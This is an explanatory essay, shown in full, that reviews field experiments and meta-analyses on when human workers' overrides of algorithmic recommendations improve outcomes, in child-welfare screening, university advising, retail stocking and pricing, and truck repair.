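The team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child in about half of the families, chosen at random. The score estimated the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, which was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. The algorithm relied mainly on the household's past dealings with the agency. It had no access to the new allegation, and workers could already look up almost everything it used. Managers encouraged the teams to check the score but didn't require it, and the teams' notes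 record it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to see how the children fared. Injury admissions were 21% lower when the team had access to the score, at about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The number of investigations didn't rise. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower.

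These estimates are not very precise. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up about 7% of the time for injuries and about 5% of the time for the index. The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance but not the way they combined them, though other ways of combining them gave broadly similar results. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. That drop is very unlikely to be chance, but the researchers hadn't registered the comparison. They detected no change in repeat reports or foster care placements. This is fairly good evidence of augmentation.

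### Using a score without following it

Surprisingly, the teams didn't investigate high-scoring children any more often when they could see the scores. At each score, the investigation rate was nearly the same with or without the tool, so anyone looking only at those rates would conclude that the workers had ignored it.

The tool changed which children teams chose to investigate at a given score. The two groups of families were alike at the start, so if the children left alone fared better in one group, teams must have been better at identifying the safe ones in that group. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool, although this estimate is also imprecise. Investigators, who normally didn't see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the tool group, compared with 6% in the other group.

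The teams' notes suggest how this happened. Workers with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to how the new allegation fitted into it. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The researchers can't rule out that any reminder to think about family history would have helped, whatever the score.

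Workers may also have been judging how much good a visit would do, which isn't the same as how much danger a child is in:

$$\text{benefit of investigating} = \text{harm if left alone} - \text{harm if investigated}.$$

A risk score can at best estimate a child's risk of harm without a visit, not how much a visit would reduce it. Suppose one child has a 40% chance of serious harm, but the agency visited last month and another visit would only lower the risk to 38%. A second child has a 15% chance, has never been visited, and a visit would lower it to 5%. Visiting the second child would reduce risk five times as much, even though the first child is in more danger. Within the previous year, the agency in the trial county had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. Outcomes improved without more investigations of high-scoring children, so Grimon and Mills infer that workers were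 weighing benefit as well as risk, but they have no direct measure of the benefit workers expected from each visit.

### Would the algorithm alone have done better?

Because the trial had no algorithm-only group, Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have done, in two ways.

The first exercise simulates leaving every decision to the algorithm. It takes the children whose teams had no tool, ranks them by score, and assumes the agency investigated the top 30%, the same share that workers actually investigated. Each child then falls into one of four groups.

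| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Harm is known | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Workers did not investigate | Known harm, minus an assumed benefit from a visit | Harm is known |

The assumption in the top right favours the algorithm heavily, because it means that skipping the families the workers chose to visit would have cost nothing. In the bottom left, a child with harm $y$ would have had harm of

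$$\max(y - R,\; H_{\min}),$$

where $R$ is the benefit of a visit and $H_{\min}$ is the harm index of a child with none of the relevant hospital visits. Nobody knows $R$, so the researchers try a range of values and assume that it is the same for every child.

Teams with the tool did better than this best case for the algorithm at any value of $R$ below one standard deviation, and about as well at higher values. A benefit of one standard deviation would be very large, about twice the difference in harm between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't. But the gap between the teams and the algorithm is not statistically significant, so the algorithm alone might have done as well or better.

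The algorithm-only rule is also a rather weak benchmark. It would ignore a clear report of sexual abuse if the family had no history with the agency, even though state law requires an investigation. A fairer comparison would be a rule that investigates whenever the law requires it and uses the score to choose among the remaining reports.

The second exercise tests whether the agency should have made workers rely on the score a little more, by requiring them to investigate every child who scored 20. When teams didn't have the tool, average harm among the children with that score whom they didn't investigate was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above the norm, so a mandatory rule might have protected some of them. When teams had the tool, the figure was only 0.1, so they had apparently already found most of the children whom the rule would have caught.

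This is the closest the trial comes to a direct test of overrides, and they look reasonable, because the high scorers whom teams chose not to investigate fared about as well as the average child. But the estimate covers few children, and the drop from 0.6 to 0.1 is significant only at the 10% level. The exercise also uses the harm children suffered as a proxy for the harm a visit could have prevented, and the two can differ.

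Grimon and Mills conclude that people using the algorithm outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone. A randomised comparison supports the first claim, but the second depends on simulations.

### Wrong scores and racial gaps in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a similar tool to screen calls. Its guidelines strongly encourage workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases, so declining to investigate one is clearly an override. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what workers did when the tool displayed a wrongly calculated score. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). They also used their experience and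 outside information to send some low-scoring cases for investigation, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

This is good evidence that the workers weren't just deferring to the score, and a strong reason to keep someone in a position to notice when software breaks. It is weaker evidence that overrides improve on a tool that works. The workers had information from the call and the records behind the score, so they could have spotted some errors without knowing anything a working tool would have missed.

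Overriding a higher share of wrong scores than of right ones also isn't enough to pass the break-even rule, because if most scores are right, most overrides may still replace good recommendations.

Workers in Allegheny County also narrowed the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues found that the gap would have been 20% if workers had followed the algorithm alone, but their decisions reduced it to 9%.

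A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. An algorithm might recommend investigating 60 of every 100 Black children and 40 of every 100 white children. If workers followed it in half of all cases and tossed a coin in the rest, they would investigate 55 and 45. The gap would fall from 20 points to 10, nearly as much as in Allegheny County, even though the workers' own decisions were random.

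By narrowing the gap, workers may have spared Black families needless investigations, which are intrusive and sometimes traumatic, or they may have missed Black children who were in danger. There is some reason to suspect that the algorithm's gap was too wide. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that the Allegheny model predicts whether an investigation will end with the child's removal from home. If the authorities have been too quick to remove Black children in the past, the model will overstate the risk to Black children now. Only later outcomes, such as injuries among children whose families were not investigated, could show whether the narrower gap was an improvement.

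The Colorado trial has such outcomes, but it included only 170 Black children, and some of the comparisons involve groups as small as 23. Without the tool, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With it, the gap almost disappeared, and harm to the low-scoring Black children didn't detectably rise. In this case the algorithm seems to have corrected the workers' decisions. The reverse was true for Hispanic and low-income children. Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating them more often than the teams did, with no sign that this would have protected them better.

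In criminal justice, overrides may widen racial gaps instead. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, cites evidence that judges' pretrial overrides more often favour white defendants. Riley also interviewed 74 people involved in the pretrial process and found that some overrides never appear in the records. In Virginia, a pretrial officer enters facts such as whether the defendant has a job, and the tool turns them into a recommendation. One officer said he didn't care whether someone's 20 hours of work a week were on the books. An officer who stretches a definition this way changes the recommendation, and a judge who accepts it will appear to have followed the algorithm.

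### Advisers at Georgia State University

University advisers can help a student in many ways, so it is harder to say what counts as an override. At Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of doing badly, and an adviser decided how to respond, for example by changing the student's courses or sending the student to a careers counsellor.

A randomised trial assigned 1,037 students who entered in 2016 either to ordinary advising or to a more intensive programme. The programme combined the software's alerts with regular reviews of each student's degree plan and specially trained advisers, who had about 150 students each. After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. None of the ten other institutions in the trial saw significant gains, and some struggled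 to carry out the programme or keep enough advisers. The trial tested the whole package, so it doesn't show how much the advisers' discretion contributed.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, tried to find out from the advisers' logs. They looked for signs that advisers were acting on facts missing from the university's data. If $A$ is the adviser's action, $Y$ is the student's later result and $X$ is the recorded data, they tested whether

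$$A \perp Y \mid X,$$

meaning that among students with the same records, the adviser's action is unrelated to how the student does. They paired students with nearly identical records and swapped the two students' interventions at random. If the swaps weaken the link between interventions and results, then the advisers' choices reflected something outside the records, or the interventions changed the results, or both.

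Five of the 20 kinds of intervention passed this test for at least one outcome. Those five accounted for 5,615 of the advisers' 8,385 interventions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked. The estimate counts every use of those five kinds, including any uses that were routine or mistaken.

An intervention could also pass without doing any good. Three of the five predicted worse results. For example, students told to make an appointment tended to get lower grades, probably because advisers mostly said this to students who had been missing appointments. Students whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to enrol the next term, but students who intend to come back are the ones who ask about schedules. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind can't establish expertise on their own, so they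 also read the advisers' notes, which are more persuasive. One adviser chose classes close together for a student whose health condition made it hard to walk far.

The researchers didn't have the software's risk scores, so they used facts recorded when students enrolled, such as high school grades and entrance test scores. An adviser who reacted to a bad first term would therefore seem to have information the algorithm lacked, even if the software was also tracking first-term grades.

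Lee and colleagues found that a score can matter little to people who also have a detailed file to read. In their experiment, admissions officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet getting the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants from an arbitrary choice of model. But the result would look the same if the officers had ignored the scores, and the experiment wasn't designed to show which decisions were right.

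### Peruvian managers who knew their staff

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment that did have an algorithm-only group. It involved 95 legal analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency and 1,405 cases against firms suspected of breaking environmental rules. An algorithm chose the cases for 56 of the analysts, and managers, who had private information about their employees, chose them for the other 39.

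The algorithm randomly assigned the cases to analysts in roughly equal lists, then calculated which cases each analyst had time to finish. It repeated this 100 times, and the agency used the assignment with the most cases projected to be finished by the end of 2023.

Analysts finished 44% of cases on time when managers made the assignments and 38% when the algorithm did. After adjustment for differences between the cases and analysts, the gap was 5 percentage points. It is significant only with that adjustment, and then only at the 10% level. Fines and appeals showed no detectable difference, so the faster work under managers doesn't seem to have come from carelessness.

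Ferreira and Cermeño León argue that managers did better than the algorithm because they gave complex cases to the right people. Experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case when managers chose, but only 3 points more likely when the algorithm did. The algorithm's disadvantage also seemed to come mainly from complex cases, though this result is weaker in another version of the analysis. However, experienced analysts weren't noticeably more likely to finish on time once the researchers accounted for other differences. So the explanation works only if experience helps with complex cases in particular, which the study doesn't test directly.

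Some of what the managers knew, such as the analysts' experience, was also in the agency's files, and a better algorithm could have used it. This algorithm drew up 34 of its 104 original lists for people the agency hadn't hired yet. Other things the managers knew, such as who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, would have been harder to put into a database.

The same algorithm worked better when it only suggested deadlines. For a random selection of cases, analysts saw suggested dates for finishing each stage. This raised on-time completion by about 4 percentage points overall, with the benefit concentrated among cases that managers had assigned. Some of the gain may have come from analysts prioritizing the cases with dates and delaying others.

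No managers got the algorithm's lists with permission to change them, so the experiment compares full discretion with none. It may also overstate how well managers usually do, because they had fewer analysts than usual to think about.

### Extra information, broader goals and team discussion

Discretion looks more useful in these services than it did among hiring managers or bail judges, although the evidence is often weaker. One likely reason is that people had important information that the algorithm lacked. The Colorado tool didn't use the new allegation, because the text of calls never reached the state's servers. Grimon and Mills suggest that this omission may even have helped, by reminding workers that their own judgment mattered. The résumé screeners in Cowgill's experiment had no such extra information.

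The workers' advantage may not last, since a current language model could read the notes from a call. Conversations may be harder to replace. Schechtman and colleagues think software could collect some of what advisers learn, but that students may share sensitive facts only with someone they trust.

The people in these studies also had goals beyond the outcomes the algorithms predicted. The Colorado score predicted foster care placement, but workers also had to obey the law, avoid needless intrusion and treat families fairly. Some Georgia State students left because another university suited them better. If an adviser helped a student make such a move, it would count as a failure in a study that measured only whether students stayed at Georgia State.

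The evidence that team discussion helps is the weakest. Colorado's teams had to reach a unanimous decision on each family, which gave every member a chance to question a bad override. Some of the disparities between groups of children fell more where teams were larger, but overall harm did not fall detectably more, and the agency didn't set team sizes at random. Georgia State's advisers seem to have used their discretion well in one-to-one meetings. An agency could test the effect of discussion by randomly assigning each report to a single worker or a team and showing the score to both.

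## Managers who override stock orders, prices and repair advice

Companies can test overrides much more easily than courts or hospitals can. A retailer makes similar decisions thousands of times a week and records its sales and earnings. It can ignore its managers' overrides on a random selection of products and measure the effect on profit. Randomising also deals with selective labels, because the company can use a product's sales in stores that stocked it to estimate how it would have sold in similar stores that didn't.

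Profit is a clearer measure than most of those used for judges or social workers, but it usually leaves out the time managers spend reviewing recommendations. An override that adds a little profit may not be worth the time it takes.

### New parts and old parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), by Kesavan and Kushwaha, reports an experiment at a chain that sells replacement car parts. A data-driven tool recommended which parts each store should stock, and the merchants who manage the chain's product range could override it. The main analysis covered 4,397 parts, each up for removal from at least 30 stores. For each part, about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, followed the tool's recommendation, and the rest followed the merchant's decision. They then compared profits, counting the margin on sales and the cost of holding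 stock.

The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the tool on parts in the growth stage of their life cycle, but worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool had little sales history for the newer parts. Merchants have much less to add once a part has ten years of sales data, but with a newer part they might know, before it shows up in sales, that a popular car is reaching the age when its water pump tends to fail.

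In one version of the analysis, the merchants' advantage on a growing part was nearly four times the tool's advantage on a mature one. The merchants still lost overall because mature and declining parts greatly outnumbered growing ones. The overall effect of overrides is a weighted average,

$$D = \sum_k w_k d_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of profit that product group $k$ would bring in under the algorithm alone, and $d_k$ is the percentage by which overrides change that group's profit.

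Suppose merchants' overrides raise profit by 20% on new parts and lower it by 10% on old ones. If new parts bring in a fifth of the profit, the overall effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4%. If they bring in half, it is +5%, although the merchants are equally skilled in both cases. The effect is zero when new parts bring in a third of the profit. In the first case, the company could raise profit by 4% instead of lowering it by 4% if it allowed overrides only on new parts.

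### Changing the forecast instead of the order

A later experiment at a US car-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to determine what to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher than when the algorithm used its own forecast.

The experiment covered 17,476 parts and 24 merchants. In the study's web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele rank the parts by gross margin (the previous year's sales times the margin per unit). The table combines some of their groups.

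| Parts, ranked by gross margin | Share of total gross margin | Effect of merchants' adjustments on profit (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 61.7% | +0.495 |
| Second 10% | 21.0% | +0.233 |
| Third 10% | 8.5% | +0.071 |
| Next 30% | 6.2% | +0.006 |
| Next 30% | 2.5% | −0.024 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.2% | +0.004 |

The average effect across all parts is +0.075, and the top 30% of parts account for slightly more than the whole gain. Each merchant had an average of about 730 parts to review, but might have saved staff time and still captured all of the benefit by reviewing only the top 220 or so.

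The merchants didn't focus their adjustments this way. Among established parts, they adjusted 82% of the top half by gross margin and 79% of the bottom half, though their changes to the top half were somewhat larger. Experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest one explanation. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in *Management Science*, the experiments show that people tend to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they know anything useful.

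For example, an algorithm predicts sales of 10 and a merchant expects 20, so she settles on 15. If she has heard that a large garage nearby is switching to the brand, she should probably move most of the way to 20. If she only has a hunch, she should stay close to 10. Always splitting the difference makes her override too little when she has information the algorithm lacks and too much when she doesn't.

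Kesavan and colleagues also work out when adjusting a forecast makes it more accurate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the algorithm's error and $\eta$ the merchant's adjustment, so that the error after the adjustment is $\varepsilon + \eta$. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta).$$

The adjustment adds noise of its own, $\sigma_\eta^2$, and reduces the variance only if

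$$\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2.$$

To improve forecasts, merchants have to lower those that are too high and raise those that are too low, reliably enough to make up for the noise they add. For decisions about quantities, this is the equivalent of the break-even rule. A merchant with real private information can still make forecasts worse if her adjustments are erratic. In this experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by offsetting the algorithm's errors, so the forecasts improved.

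Merchants improved forecasts most for growing parts, cutting the average squared error from 5.98 to 2.35, but barely changed it for established parts (2.26 to 2.25). Yet growing parts made up only 3% of the total, and most of the profit gain came from established parts with high gross margins. A bigger improvement in accuracy doesn't always bring a bigger increase in profit, because a small error on a part that earns a lot can cost more than a large error on one that hardly sells.

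It isn't clear why merchants raised profit in this experiment and lowered it in the earlier one. When a merchant changes only the forecast, the algorithm still calculates the stock, which may prevent some mistakes. The experiments also covered different decisions, since the earlier one concentrated on parts that stores might drop. Neither experiment compared changing the forecast with overriding the final recommendation.

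### Volatile demand and pressure from store owners

Choi, Forker and colleagues studied stocking decisions at a retailer that supplies nearly half a million car parts but has room for only 25,000 in its average store. A model predicts which parts are most likely to sell at each location, and a few managers can override it. The managers chose which recommendations to override, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment's.

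*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, a research summary in FM magazine, reports that managers overrode 48% of a model's recommendations in one product category. Overrides that were probably mistaken made up 38% of all decisions, so managers were right to override in about 10%, or roughly one override in five. In another 10% of decisions, they followed the model when they might have improved on it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that always following the model would have been right in about 80% of decisions, while the managers were right in 53%.

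Even so, Choi and colleagues found that overrides improved stocking decisions for new parts and for parts with volatile demand. Managers anticipated changes in the chance of a sale better than the model did. They evidently had some sense of where the model was weak, but they were only slightly more likely to override it in these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to only about 50%.

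Human judgment doesn't always help more in volatile markets. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a field experiment on retail demand forecasts and found that people helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low. Findings on volatility may differ because a person has an advantage in an unpredictable market only if she knows something about what will move it, and otherwise her adjustments just add noise.

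Some of the car-parts stores belonged to independent owners, who were more careful with cash and tended to see the model as a ploy to sell them stock. Managers overrode the model no more often for these stores than for the company's own, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores called for less stock than the model recommended, compared with 7% for company stores. These reductions made stocking decisions worse, because the parts that managers left out would often have sold.

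That is a conflicting incentive from the company's point of view, but the measure may leave out a cost to the owner, because a part that eventually sells can still be a poor use of money if it sits on the shelf for eleven months first.

AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), another summary of the research, says that specialists dedicated to planning the product range made worse decisions than generalists. It also says that the value of overrides depends on getting varied information that the model can't capture. Generalists may have done better because they hear more of this information.

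### Switching off price changes at Zalando

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm's prices take effect unless a manager changes them. Each week the algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts, then chooses the discounts that are expected to earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Safeguards, such as a limit on how much a price can change in a week, prevent overly large changes based on uncertain forecasts.

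Category managers follow fashion trends closely and may notice that a style is losing popularity before it shows in the sales data. But they can only lower prices, and they set the same discount in every country, even if a coat is selling well in one and badly in another. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) covers a period when managers' changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

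For the first of their two experiments, the researchers predicted how each price change the managers proposed would affect the profit margin compared with the algorithm's price, and kept only the half with the worst predictions. This left about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the changes on a random selection of these products without telling the managers.

Blocking managers' price changes raised prices by about 36% and cut revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profit on these products was small to begin with. When Huelden and colleagues split the sample in two by predicted quality, one half was losing money under the managers' prices. The gain from blocking was 58% smaller in the half with the better predictions.

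The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked all of the managers' price changes in the treatment group. Across all products, profit was 3.6% lower with the changes blocked, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 2%. The result was clearer for the products that managers had repriced.

| Products repriced by managers | Effect of blocking on revenue | Effect of blocking on profit |
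|---|---|---|
| All | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Worse half by predicted quality | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Better half by predicted quality | −51% | −32% |

So the managers' more promising changes made the company a good deal of money. The average of −13% again combines opposite effects. Suppose these products earn €100 with the managers' changes in place, €54 of it from the better half. Blocking all the changes would lose about €17 on the better half and gain about €5 on the worse half, a net loss of about €12. Blocking only the changes in the worse half would gain about €5.

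The evidence for the €5 figure is weak, however. Blocking overrides had a large effect on profit in the first experiment but no clear effect in the worse half of the second, which should resemble the first experiment's whole sample. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of products in this comparison. Percentages of a very small profit are also hard to compare between experiments. A company that wanted to limit overrides in this way, or cap their number as in an experiment with vending machines, would do well to test the rule on its own products first.

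Huelden and colleagues think the managers helped mainly by going beyond the algorithm's guardrails. If a dress suddenly goes out of fashion, the right discount may be 50%, but the guardrails may allow the algorithm only a smaller one that week. A manager may be confident enough to make the large cut. If this explanation is right, looser guardrails might produce some of the same gain, though the algorithm would also make more large cuts that turned out to be mistakes.

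Measuring profit over two weeks may also undervalue the managers' discounts. Managers often cut prices to clear excess stock, and the benefit may come months later, when the company has fewer unsold winter coats to get rid of. The extra revenue also helps to meet the revenue target. However, the figures leave out the time managers spend on price changes. An average category contains about 39,000 products, and a second group of managers has to approve the changes in batches.

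### Loan rates and sales quotes

How useful discretion looks also depends on how good the central prices are. Phillips, Simsek and van Ryzin (2015) studied a car lender that set list prices for its loans centrally but let local sales staff adjust them. Local staff may know what a rival has offered or how badly a customer wants the car. According to Columbia Business School, their adjustments benefited the lender, but it could have done better by using the information behind its list prices to set an optimised price for each market. The researchers estimated that this would have raised profit by up to 27% over its level with local discretion.

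The lender earned more with staff discretion than it would have with its list prices, but optimised prices would have earned it up to 27% more than discretion did. Staff were correcting list prices that were too crude, and much of the improvement they made didn't require private information. The 27% comes from a simulation that has to predict how many borrowers would have accepted prices that nobody offered them. Profit on loans also leaves out the time staff spend haggling and the unfairness of charging similar borrowers different rates.

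In business-to-business sales, a model that imitates salespeople can set better prices than they do. According to Huelden and colleagues, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a model of salespeople's past pricing, and its recommendations raised profits in a field experiment. The model applied the salespeople's rules more consistently than they did, much as the low-skill bail judges would have done better by sticking to their habits. The thesis *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* concludes that the model set better prices in most cases, but that people should price uncommon products and quote for unfamiliar clients. Past data are a poor guide in these cases, as they are for new car parts.

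### Truck technicians who leave alerts alone

Repair decisions differ from stocking and pricing because the algorithm may predict a problem without recommending what to do about it. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied about 700 heavy trucks belonging to a consumer goods company. Each truck typically produces around 4,000 sensor readings and 10 fault codes a day, and a technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks. In March 2020 the company bought an AI tool that uses these signals to alert technicians when a breakdown looks likely.

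The tool used only data that the technicians could already see, but there was too much of it for anyone to read. The technicians also knew about factors affecting cost that the tool did not use, such as whether a part was available or how busy the workshop was.

They repaired the truck in the same week after only 36.6% of high-severity alerts. That sounds like automation neglect, but it may be quite sensible. If a breakdown costs $B$, a repair costs $C$ and the chance of a breakdown is $\pi$, then, ignoring the option of waiting another week, a repair is worthwhile when

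$$\pi > \frac{C}{B}.$$

Harris and Yellen's full model allows for waiting. They estimate that technicians' average threshold for repair was about 11.5% after the tool arrived. Their figures on the tool's accuracy imply that about 14% of high-severity alerts came before a breakdown. The risk without repairs must have been higher, because some repairs prevented breakdowns. Still, many alerts were probably close to the threshold, and a technician facing an unusually expensive repair could reasonably leave the truck on the road.

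The frequency of repairs and breakdowns did not change noticeably after the tool arrived. But the pandemic had also made parts harder to get, and the study had no control group. Harris and Yellen therefore used repair decisions to estimate how risky the technicians thought each truck was. The accuracy of those beliefs, measured by AUC as it was for the radiologists, rose from 0.60 before the tool to 0.70 with it. The researchers' best prediction from the same data had an AUC of 0.78.

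They then simulated the effect of better beliefs with repair costs held at their earlier level. The tool saved $240 per truck per year if a breakdown cost $5,000, and $480 if it cost $10,000. This was about 85% of what perfect knowledge of each truck's risk would have saved. With breakdowns at $5,000, technicians spent about $300 less on repairs, while breakdowns cost about $60 more. The company had bought the tool to warn of breakdowns, but it saved money mainly because technicians stopped making expensive repairs to trucks that didn't need them.

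This evidence of augmentation depends heavily on the model. In the model, a technician who skips a repair because he is overworked looks the same as one who faces a high repair cost. The estimated savings also don't subtract the price of the tool. Harris and Yellen didn't simulate a rule of repairing a truck after every alert and never otherwise, so the study can't show how much the technicians' discretion was worth. Such a rule would ignore repair costs, and would miss most breakdowns if it relied on high-severity alerts, because only 21% of breakdowns followed one.

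## What meta-analyses of human-AI combinations show

Merchants' overrides lowered profit in one car-parts experiment and raised it in another, so the result of a single study may not hold in the next case. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect and find conditions that make it larger or smaller.

The older meta-analyses compare experts with formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such comparisons. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared the two ways of combining information about job and university applicants. Predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later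 job performance when a formula combined the information, and 0.28 when experts did.

Neither meta-analysis tests overrides.

### 106 experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues comes much closer to testing them, because a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95% of the systems it covers. From 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, the researchers kept the 74 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 results because many had several conditions or measures.

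Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' $g$. It expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}\right) \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}.$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two groups' average scores, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of participants, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

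In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, people with the AI were right 14 percentage points more often than people alone and 4 points less often than the AI alone. Suppose each group had 50 participants and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (both numbers are invented). The small-sample correction is then 0.992, and the combination's $g$ is 0.992 × 14/10 = 1.39 compared with people alone and 0.992 × (−4)/10 = −0.40 compared with the AI alone.

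The size of $g$ depends as much on the spread between participants as on the difference in accuracy. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the same four-point loss would give a $g$ of only −0.20. Converting a $g$ back into errors or money therefore requires knowing how much participants varied in that experiment.

On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39). The combinations therefore showed augmentation, meaning a gain over people alone, but no synergy, meaning a gain over both. On a task with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with an AI would score about six points above people alone and two points below whichever was better alone.

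### Compared with the AI alone

The benchmark behind the −0.23 is sometimes the AI and sometimes the person, so the figure doesn't show that people's overrides made the AI's results worse. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) encourages that misreading by saying that human-AI teams didn't surpass AI systems working on their own.

In the paper's supplement, human-AI combinations did better than the AI alone, the algorithm-only benchmark, by 0.30, with a plausible range of −0.03 to 0.62. This slightly favours discretion, but the figure averages two very different situations.

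| Which did better alone | Results | Combination compared with people alone | Combination compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 |
| People | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 |
| All results | 370 | +0.64 | +0.30 |

When the AI was better than people, letting them overrule it lowered performance by 0.53 standard deviations. When people were better, the combination beat the AI alone by 2.20 standard deviations, which isn't surprising, since they could ignore a weak AI. Few organisations would let the weaker AI decide alone, so the gain is weak evidence that real overrides are worthwhile, and the loss is the greater concern.

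When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than people alone by 0.40. People therefore weren't simply splitting the difference between their own answer and the AI's, which would always have put the combination's performance between the two. In the bird-picture experiment, for example, the AI misclassified 27 of every 100 pictures, and people using it got 17 more right than it did, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors. The AI had the same error rate on fake reviews, but there people introduced four more errors per 100 reviews than they corrected.

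### Decisions, content and explanations

The type of task mattered too. On decisions, which included numerical estimates as well as choices from a list, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.27. On creating content, such as text or images, it did better by 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks is not, because only 34 of the 370 results came from them.

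Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work suits a partnership because it mixes inspiration with routine filling-in. But the AI was probably weaker than the people in most creation tasks, since the combination beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by only 0.52, and this may explain why the combination did well on them. The researchers tested each feature separately, so they can't tell whether creation tasks are especially suited to a partnership or the AI of 2020 to 2023 wasn't very good at them.

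Losses were larger for yes-or-no answers (−0.53) and numerical answers (−0.81), while choices among several categories showed no clear gain or loss. These results are discouraging for discretion over bail, loans or stock, since those decisions are mostly yes-or-no or numerical.

Explaining the AI's answer made almost no difference. The average effect was −0.25 with an explanation and −0.21 without one. The average was somewhat better when people saw how confident the AI was (−0.12, compared with −0.29 when they didn't), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

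Explanations may help only people who can find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed all 74 papers and found that most experiments never told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations were associated with synergy when participants got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. The paper calls the benefit of feedback tentative, and the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. If the finding is right, the laboratory results understate what an experienced loan officer could do and are more relevant to an employer who never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

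### How far to trust the average

The results vary widely. In 44% of results from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination did better than either the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Under their model, true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. A manager can therefore infer very little about her own firm from the average effect of −0.23.

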